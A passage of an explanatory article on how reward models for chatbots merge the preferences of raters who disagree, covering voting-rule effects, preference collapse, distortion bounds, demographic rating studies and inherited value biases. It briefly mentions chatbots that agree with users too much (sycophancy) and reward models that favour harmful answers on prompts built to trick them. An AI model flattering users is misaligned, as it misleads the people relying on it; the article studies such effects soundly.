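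Ordinary quality checks can have the same effect. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 American raters, including people who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Someone with a very strict or very relaxed idea of safety could honestly use one label throughout, though doing so usually suggests carelessness. The researchers had planned for equal numbers in three age groups, but the final pool had 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. Recruitment, removal or both could have caused the imbalance.

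## What happens when raters who disagree are merged into one score?

Careful, consistent raters can still disagree, but a reward model gives each answer only one score. Suppose two groups compare the same two answers to the immigration question. Group 1 chooses answer A 80% of the time, and group 2 chooses it 30% of the time. If group 1 makes 70% of the comparisons, A wins 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of them, and a reward model that fits these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. If group 1 makes 30% of the comparisons, A wins 45% of them and scores 0.20 lower than B. B scores higher whenever group 1 makes less than 40% of the comparisons.

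The next table adds the reinforcement learning step, for a starting model that gives A and B equal chances.

| Group 1's share of comparisons | A's share of wins | A's score lead | Model gives A at β = 1 | Model gives A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |

As with a single group of raters, β = 1 reproduces the pool's overall split, while β = 0.1 makes the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. With the first pool and β = 0.1, the model gives B only twice in a thousand answers, although group 2 makes 30% of the comparisons and usually prefers B. Small changes in recruitment also have a larger effect at β = 0.1. If group 1's share rises from 35% to 45%, the model goes from giving A 27% of the time to 73%, even though no rater's preferences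 have changed.

A developer who sees only the scores also cannot tell what kind of disagreement produced them. A's lead would be 0.62 whether every rater chose A 65% of the time or 65% of raters always chose A and the rest always chose B.

A second comparison from each rater would help tell these pools apart. Suppose everyone judges two similar pairs, and only the rater's underlying leaning links the two choices. If all raters are alike, 46% will choose A once and B once. In the two-group pool 35% will, and in the firmly divided pool nobody will. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of rater a pool contains. Many raters already make far more than two, but standard reward models don't use who made which choice.

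### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's group, the instructions the rater received, or momentary lapses of attention.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of the customers who rate its answers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit of an answer by 1 point for these raters, who make up 80% of the total, and raises it by 10 points for each of the others. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 points of benefit on average, but 80% of raters prefer the answer that leaves it out. If the model initially mentioned the grant in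 half of its answers, full optimization would reduce that to 20% at β = 1 and to about one answer in a million at β = 0.1.

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers, but not how much it matters to them. On some rating forms, raters also mark how strong their preference is, but Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost all developers reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always rank answers by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also warn that a system that gave full weight to intensity could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences.

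Merged scores do rank answers by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each answer independently. Raters' slips of attention might work roughly like that, but political disagreement does not, because people who rate answer A highly tend to rate answer B poorly.

### Why the score works like a Borda count

The merged score follows the majority when there are two answers, but it follows the Borda count when there are three or more. This voting rule scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win, on average, against the others. Suppose the raters also see answer C, an essay that sets out both positions, and group 1 again makes 70% of the comparisons.

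| Comparison | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| A chosen over C | 65% | 20% | 51.5% |
| C chosen over B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Answer A beats both other answers head to head, but C gets the highest score because its average win rate is 59.25%, compared with 58.25% for A.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry scores always follow this order under ideal conditions. Training adjusts an answer's score r until raising or lowering it no longer improves the fit. For each answer y, that happens when the predicted and actual average win rates are equal:

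average over z of 1/(1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

Here z is a randomly drawn opponent. The left-hand side rises as r_y rises, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In the example, a fully optimized model that started out equally likely to give each answer would, with β = 0.1, give C 57% of the time, A 43% of the time and B about once in 3,000 answers. This effect could be one reason some chatbots survey both sides of a contested question, apart from any instruction to do so. Critics of the Borda count object that it can reward bland answers.

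The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Suppose the developers add two more essays that say the same as C in different words, and raters are indifferent between the three versions. Each version of C now wins 54.6% of its comparisons on average and A wins 54.9%, so A comes first. Language models produce many such near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones, but developers must then decide how to measure similarity.

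Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 1 chose C over B only 60% of the time instead of 70%, C's average win rate would fall to 55.75% and A would take first place. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a model that chooses between two options at a time, using the probabilities that the reward model predicts. Each person then gets the same average benefit as if a randomly drawn rater had decided each question, and raters who, when honest, always choose the option they prefer gain nothing by lying. Strong optimization breaks this equivalence, because the model then gives the higher-scoring option more often than the raters chose it.

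Even letting a randomly chosen rater decide can leave some people worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, then simulated merging those preferences. Some people would have done better if the model had picked at random between each pair of answers.

### Do the Borda conditions hold in practice?

The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that each answer is compared with others drawn at random, and that training can set each answer's score freely. Real projects meet these conditions only roughly. They collect a few ratings for a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the reward model has to estimate the rest.

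A real reward model also uses the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can reverse even a unanimous preference. The proof covers reward models that add up fixed features of an answer, and others have extended it to more flexible models. It doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Many developers also replace the individual choices with a majority vote before training. If five raters judge each comparison in the first two-group pool, A wins the vote 76% of the time instead of 65%, and its score lead rises from 0.62 to 1.18. With very large panels, only the number of head-to-head contests an answer wins would matter, so A would beat C in the three-answer example. Majority voting therefore changes the voting rule, even when a developer treats it as routine data cleaning.

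### Scores that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that give each answer a distribution of scores. In one version the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that raters prefer A is then:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons, without any information about the raters.

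The researchers tested this on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some comparisons reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, and hid which was which. They then measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the two combined, so the method had detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

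Developers can use the spread to penalize disputed answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The version with fixed scores did so 32% of the time, but only 13% of the time when the researchers used a cautious score from the lower part of each distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

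The test involved two sets of instructions, which is an easier split to detect than one between political groups. A single pair of answers cannot reveal the spread. When A wins 65% of comparisons, the formula requires only that the gap between the means is 0.39 times the combined spread, so a small gap with little disagreement fits as well as a large gap with a lot. The model has to infer which case applies from comparisons with other answers. If developers penalize disputed answers on immigration, they will probably push the language model further towards essays like C.

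### Preference collapse

The starting model in the two-group example was neutral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the effect of a starting model that isn't. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model virtually ignores a minority's preferences.

A model can collapse to a single answer when training maximizes the score without any penalty for moving away from the starting model. An answer that 51% of raters prefer then appears every time. The penalty prevents this, but it also carries over the starting model's lean, so an answer that most raters prefer can still almost disappear. Suppose the starting model gives A only 1% of the time. With the first two-group pool and β = 1, the trained model gives A 1.8% of the time, although A won 65% of the comparisons.

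Xiao and colleagues looked for lopsided starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing the probabilities that the starting model gave them. One answer was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers the probability of a text. This effect makes the results weaker evidence about opinions. Many different essays can argue for A, so one short essay for B can be far more probable than one long essay for A even if the model argues for each view equally often.

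Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with a reward for variety, equal to −log(new probability). At the optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to exp(reward), and the starting model has no influence. When they applied this to every possible text, OPT-1.3B's output became far less like natural language, probably because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible answers. They therefore limited the change to answers with a reasonably high probability under the starting model. On a measure where 0 means that the model's preferences match the reward model's exactly, the gap fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

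Even a model that matched the pool perfectly would reproduce only that pool's preferences, giving A 65% of the time with the first two-group pool and 45% with the second. Matching is also a poor goal for questions with a correct answer, because the model would reproduce the raters' misconceptions. The theory requires β = 1, and developers may optimize much harder than that.

### How far can the result fall short?

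Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people could lose when the preferences of raters who disagree are merged. They assume that each answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

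Each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score is k times its utility for that person. A larger k means that people choose the better answer more reliably. The curve that turns score gaps into probabilities flattens at the ends, so the comparisons underweight strong preferences. Suppose k is 4.6, so that people choose the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time. Suppose also that about 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second chooses B 61% of the time, so the two answers tie overall, even though A's average utility is more than twice B's (0.187 versus 0.081).

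Now suppose there are many answers like B. All the comparisons are ties, so nothing in the data marks A out, and any method must guess. By pushing this construction to its limit, Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k))

For k = 4.6 this is 2.34. For k = 1, where people choose the best answer over the worst 73% of the time, it is only 1.08. If people make more errors when they care less, their less reliable choices reveal more about how strong their preferences are.

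A method called Nash learning achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Standard preference training does worse. With no penalty for leaving the starting model, its worst-case distortion at k = 4.6 is above 2.34 but at most 2.34 squared, about 5.5. With a limit on how far the model may move, its distortion can grow exponentially with k. If the developers choose the pairs in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper bound.

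The exponential result depends on raters mostly comparing answers with one that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons and becomes less accurate on the answers the language model actually gives. Developers often generate the compared answers with the starting model, which avoids this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be in that case, so the worst figures may not apply to ordinary practice.

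The theorems also make other strong assumptions, namely that one person's utility can be compared with another's, that everyone has the same k, and that the model can reach the optimum for each question separately. But raters differ greatly in consistency, and chatbots have to generalize between questions. Average utility also doesn't show who benefits. In the three-answer example, A beats both alternatives, so Nash learning with no limit on movement would give A every time, and group 2 would never get an answer it prefers. Other methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, aim to help the worst-off group instead.

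Measured losses have been much milder than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They assumed that people always choose the coffee they rate higher, which makes the theoretical limit on distortion infinite. When Nash learning chose one mix of coffees for everyone, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28. An untrained mix of all four coffees did better, at 1.12. Learning from the merged comparisons raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups.

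When Brodkey and colleagues let the mix vary with people's age, coffee expertise and other traits, the worst-off group's distortion fell to 1.08. The study did not test standard preference training, and people may disagree less sharply about coffee than about immigration.

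## Does changing who rates change the trained model?

In theory, a small change in who rates can reverse which of two answers scores higher. To measure the practical effect, researchers have to train separate models on different people's ratings and compare the models' outputs. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with seven open models in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*.

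The researchers recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The answers came from 1,761 prompt–answer pairs about gender. Many prompts were provocative, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety filtering wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

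Each answer received about three ratings on each quality, and in 85% of cases the raters did not all choose the same point on the five-point scale. When someone rated an answer as emotionally aware, they also rated it as toxic about a fifth of the time.

### How the groups' ratings differed

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 40% of women called an answer toxic, about 35% of men would. By the same conversion, if 40% of White raters found an answer emotionally aware, about 49% of Black raters would, and if 40% of liberal raters did, about 46% of conservative raters would.

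These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Of the researchers' 70 comparisons between groups, seven were significant, all with p-values of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one result that strong on average. Their statistical model also allowed for some people being stricter than others.

Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Black and White raters did not differ on toxicity, and neither did liberals and conservatives, although both pairs had differed in earlier studies of offensive posts. Those studies used different material, so two groups that rate one subject differently may not differ on another.

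Members of the same group also disagreed with one another. Within each group, agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learns from conflicting judgements rather than from a standard that women share.

### Training on one group at a time

The researchers trained the models with DPO, treating the better-rated of two answers to the same prompt as the preferred one. But each person rated only five answers drawn at random, so at most about 25 of the 1,095 people would have seen two answers to the same prompt. Most pairs must therefore compare ratings from two different people. Some of these "preferences" will exist only because a lenient person rated one answer and a strict person rated the other.

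For each comparison, the researchers trained two versions of every model, one on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each version's responses from 0 to 1 and marked whether they showed emotional awareness. The table shows the average difference across the seven models.

| Versions compared | Quality | Difference | p-value |
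|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini found emotional awareness in about five more answers out of every hundred.

The p-values show that the differences recur across models, but not that they would recur with other raters, because all seven models learned from the same people's ratings. The sample included 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The study didn't train models on two random halves of the same group, which would have shown how much two versions differ by chance. Versions of the same model did vary in ways that had little to do with the ratings. For example, versions of the largest model scored from 51% to 61% on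 a general-knowledge test of 1,000 questions.

Changing who rated a quality seemed to affect only that quality in the trained model. Versions trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and versions trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness did not differ significantly in toxicity. Yet the two qualities are linked, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, and training on emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15. If these side effects are proportional to the main effects, the toxicity gap of 0.035 between the versions trained on women's and men's ratings would produce a difference of only 0.01 in emotional awareness, which the researchers could easily have missed. The gap in emotional awareness between the versions trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings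 should have produced a toxicity difference of about 0.09, so the lack of one is better evidence that the effect was limited to the rated quality.

### Whose idea of emotional awareness?

Black and conservative raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Generosity alone can't explain this, because DPO uses only the order of two answers, and adding a point to every rating in a group leaves that order unchanged. The groups may have disagreed about which answers were more emotionally aware. Alternatively, the generous ratings may have bunched near the top of the scale, leaving fewer pairs with a clear difference to learn from.

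The judge could also be responsible. If White and Black raters value different signs of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini scores by the signs that White raters value, it would give the White-trained versions higher scores even if Black readers found the Black-trained versions more aware. Occhipinti and colleagues found such a lean in most of the post-trained judges they tested, although on other tasks.

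Ali and colleagues checked the judge by asking two experts to assess 50 answers, and the experts agreed with it 85% of the time. That check is too coarse for differences this small, because if the judge departs from human opinion on 15% of answers, a modest bias in those cases could produce a five-point gap. The study therefore shows that the groups' ratings produced measurably different models, but not that one group's ratings made a model more emotionally aware. To settle that, people from each group would have to rate both versions without knowing which was which.

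### Raters compared with design choices

The same study used toxicity ratings from all raters to test five ways of handling disagreement. The next table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models. The numbers of ratings are calculated from the size of the dataset and the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Ratings available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
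| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating gave about three times as much training data as most of the other methods and 20 times as much as unanimity. Unanimity may have done poorly mostly because it left too few examples. But the amount of data can't explain the whole pattern, because averaging used a third as many ratings and did almost as well as keeping them all.

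Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority views. But averaging also reduces each answer to a single rating, so its results don't fit that explanation well. A simpler explanation is that there was often no majority. With about three raters and five options, all three often chose differently, and the researchers broke ties at random. If three people rate an answer 1, 2 and 5, the majority rating is a random pick from the three, while the average rounds to 3. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than picking one person. The experiment is good evidence for using all the information in the ratings, but weaker evidence that preserving disagreement makes models safer.

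The rating scale and the training method also affected the results. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale and by 0.198 when the scale was reduced to two options, though the two-option version also dropped all neutral ratings and so had less data. In a test that combined toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, lowered it by 0.020.

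For toxicity, the choice between women and men as raters made less difference (0.035) than the choice between keeping every rating and majority voting (0.084). The same may not be true of emotional awareness, for which the researchers did not test different ways of handling disagreement. Training on everyone's ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, and the gaps between groups (0.046 and 0.049) were more than half that.

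These effect sizes may not carry over to commercial chatbots. All seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and were "uncensored" versions, so their toxicity had more room to fall than usual. Toxicity can't fall by 0.242 in a chatbot that rarely writes anything toxic. Because every prompt concerned gender, the results also don't show how much raters' politics would matter on a question like immigration.

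### Traits that nobody meant to teach

Raters can also change a model in ways that neither they nor its developers intended. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on people's preferences wrote longer answers, with 71 more characters in the first reply and 297 more over a whole conversation. People preferred longer answers, and much of the fine-tuned models' advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

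Many raters prefer longer answers. More troublingly, a model might pick up opinions typical of its raters' country from conversations unrelated to them. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model could pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers written by another model that had it.

One small experiment tested this with the PRISM chatbot ratings. The researchers took about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), leaving out conversations about values or controversial subjects. They trained four copies of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, one on each country's pairs, and gave the copies questions from international opinion surveys.

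The copies did not take on their raters' national opinions. All four scored about 0.74 out of 1 for similarity to British and American opinion, and 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity to Chilean and Mexican opinion. The British-trained copy was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean-trained copy was.

The two copies differed faintly in style. On everyday prompts, the American-trained copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained copy used more question marks. These three were the only reliable differences among 22 measures, and one would be expected by chance. A program that guessed which copy had written a text was right 52.7% of the time. Always guessing the American-trained copy would have been right 51.7% of the time, because that copy had written more of the texts.

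This null result is only partly reassuring, because the model was tiny and 600 pairs is very little data. The pairs were also noisy. A gap of two points on a 100-point scale was enough to count as a preference, but some participants' scores for an identical exchange varied by much more. An effect that appears only in larger models or with much more data would not have shown up.

### Why do chatbots overuse certain words?

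The most familiar example of an unintended trait is chatbots' overuse of words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training could be the cause.

They first asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the base model and the post-trained one, to continue the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" about once in 2.3 million words, and the post-trained model used it about 113 times in 2.2 million. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had. The overuse therefore seems to arise after pretraining. But the post-trained model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

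In the second step, Juzek and Ward tested which wording people prefer. They had the post-trained model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers whom technology companies often hire. In the 4,039 choices left after removing careless participants, people chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

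If the starting model wrote both kinds of text equally often, even that small preference would lead it to write the wordier kind 72% of the time after full optimization at β = 0.1.

The preference is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero rather than from 50%, which would mean no preference. Testing the same estimate against 50% gives a p-value of about 0.13, so there may be no preference at all. People also chose the version containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, although that word had the largest increase of any. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed the word and disliked it. The raters who trained the early chatbots would have had less reason to see such words as signs of AI writing.

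### Did African raters teach chatbots to "delve"?

In April 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the *Guardian* that chatbots use "delve" so often because companies outsource rating to countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in formal English. The idea spread widely, and the software developer Willison called it "a pretty solid theory".

Juzek and Ward's experiment with 400 people does not test this theory. Most participants were African, but there was no comparison group from elsewhere, so the researchers could not tell whether any preference came from the participants' dialect, their age (30 on average) or the task itself. People anywhere may treat impressive words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. Juzek and Ward also removed every text containing "delve" or 20 other notorious words, because readers might recognise them.

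Juzek and Ward's earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), counts mildly against the theory. They searched collections of several national varieties of English and found none in which the overused words were especially common. But each collection had only about a million words, too few to measure rare words well. They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts, and the participants tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence.

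Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for Nigerian influence in a different way. In March 2024 the data company Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers' access to its rating platform. Meta released Llama 2 before the cutoff and Llama 3.1 four months after it, so Nigerians may have helped to train Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. Chooi infers that Meta used Scale AI's workers, but Meta has not confirmed this.

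Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words occur in the models' writing and in collections of Nigerian and American English. The distance measure runs from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
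| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Post-training moved Llama 2 away from both varieties of English, not towards Nigerian English as Chooi concludes. It moved the model slightly less far from Nigerian English, but the difference is 0.003, and the two collections cover different kinds of writing, which could matter more than a gap of that size.

The evidence on contractions is more suggestive. After post-training, Llama 2 favoured forms such as "it is", which are more common in formal Nigerian writing, while Llama 3.1 moved towards "it's". The word "delve" shows the opposite pattern, if any. Word pairs containing it appeared 7 times in the post-trained Llama 2's output and 12 times in that of Llama 3.1, which Nigerians probably did not help to train. Chooi considers these counts too small to be conclusive.

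Even if the two releases clearly differed in style, the cause would be uncertain, because Meta changed other parts of its post-training between them, including the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. If contractors wrote some of those examples, a model could have learned their style by imitating them, whatever the raters preferred.

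## Does a reward model learn only what its raters preferred?

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has been through pretraining, and often post-training too. Developers replace the part that gives each possible next token a probability with a part that outputs a single number, then train the model on raters' comparisons. When that training starts, the model still has nearly everything it learned from the text it was trained on.

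Theoretical work often leaves out influences other than the raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies why chatbots agree with their users too much, assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them all, so any consistent bias in the scores comes from the raters. Real projects fall far short of these assumptions. If raters compare essays on immigration but none on rent control, the scores for rent control depend on how the model connects the two subjects, which it learned mostly in pretraining.

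### Scoring every word

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for traits that reward models keep from their base models. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

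In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into "agency" (achievement and independence, such as "success") and "communion" (relationships, such as "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so the models were not just favouring certain words whatever the question.

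The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the family that favours a category would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. The contrast is also relative, since communion words outnumbered agency words among the top ten in both families. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models, and five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

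A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. In rankings of the best thing, Llama-based models placed words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. In rankings of the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family placed the words higher in both rankings, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than for the values.

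Christian and colleagues also found the agency–communion contrast in the underlying language models, including the base models. Reward models often start from post-trained versions, which the judgements of Meta's or Google's own raters have already influenced. Base models come before that stage, so finding the contrast in them suggests that it comes from pretraining.

They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma gives a token probability p and Llama gives it probability q, its score is:

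score = (p + q)/2 × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps out junk tokens that neither model would write. "Freedom" had the highest score of any word, and "Love" had the lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### The same comparisons, different starting models

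Existing reward models differ in more than the model they were trained from, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed only during the first third of training. The narrowing stopped during the first of two passes through the data, and the second pass did not close the gap. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

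New comparisons helped more. In runs on a second dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, the two families converged on these words at roughly 100,000. However, a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may preserve its leanings too. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 leaned even further towards communion than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after training on 106,000 comparisons.

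For a large developer, 100,000 comparisons is not many. The ready-made reward model that Apertus's developers used was trained on 26 million pairs. But the 100,000 figure comes from two small models and one question about the greatest thing ever, so it is not a general threshold, and other values may need more data. The earlier study used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, but those answers are far shorter than an essay on immigration. Neither study used these reward models to train a chatbot and check what it would tell users.

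Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, provide some evidence about finished models. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on two sets of preference data, using both DPO and reinforcement learning, then asked what a speaker would say about, for example, a listener's disappointing cake. Qwen gave more weight than Llama to conveying accurate information with every dataset and method. Both models gave it more weight when trained on data that emphasised truthfulness than on data that emphasised harmlessness, but they did not converge. Each run used the preference data only once, so longer training might have brought them closer.

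### Stereotypes and model families

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on pairs of sentences, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, while none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the alternative. An overall average can hide such differences. One Llama-based model from Skywork chose the stereotype 51% of the time overall, but 64% of the time for gender and 43% for race.

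In one study, reward models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark were better at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes. But this link disappeared among models built from the same base-model family, so family predicted stereotyping better than rank did. The study cannot show that the base model was the cause, because it compared existing models and newer families may also have had better preference data.

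The other 11 models, which were trained with DPO, showed little preference for gender or occupational stereotypes. A DPO model's score for an answer reflects only how training changed that answer's probability, so it excludes any bias the starting model already had. This result fits the idea that dedicated reward models inherit these stereotypes from their starting models, though the study did not test that idea. DPO-trained chatbots do not necessarily write fewer stereotypes, because their answers still reflect the starting model's bias.

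Some biases differ between reward models built on the same family of language models. In a test that changed only the gendered words in a sentence, the same Skywork model chose the male version over the female one 73% of the time, while another Llama-based model showed no clear preference. Adding an explicit instruction cut Skywork's figure to 61%, so part of the bias came from how the researchers posed the task.

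### Whose opinions score highest?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with American survey respondents on 493 questions. The models scored each answer option, and a formula turned the scores into percentages, treated as the share of a population choosing each option. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. How closely they matched depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of the 60 demographic groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Instructions to answer as a member of a particular group did not reliably improve the match.

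The finding about education is surprising, since Occhipinti and colleagues found that AI judges were closest to graduates. It may come partly from the formula, which turns small differences in score into nearly equal percentages. If a model scores one of two options 0.1 higher, the formula gives 52.5% and 47.5%. That matches a group split 50–50 better than one split 80–20, even if the model has almost no preference. Groups with more evenly spread answers would then seem better represented. The poor match with people at the political extremes fits this explanation, because they probably agree with one another more.

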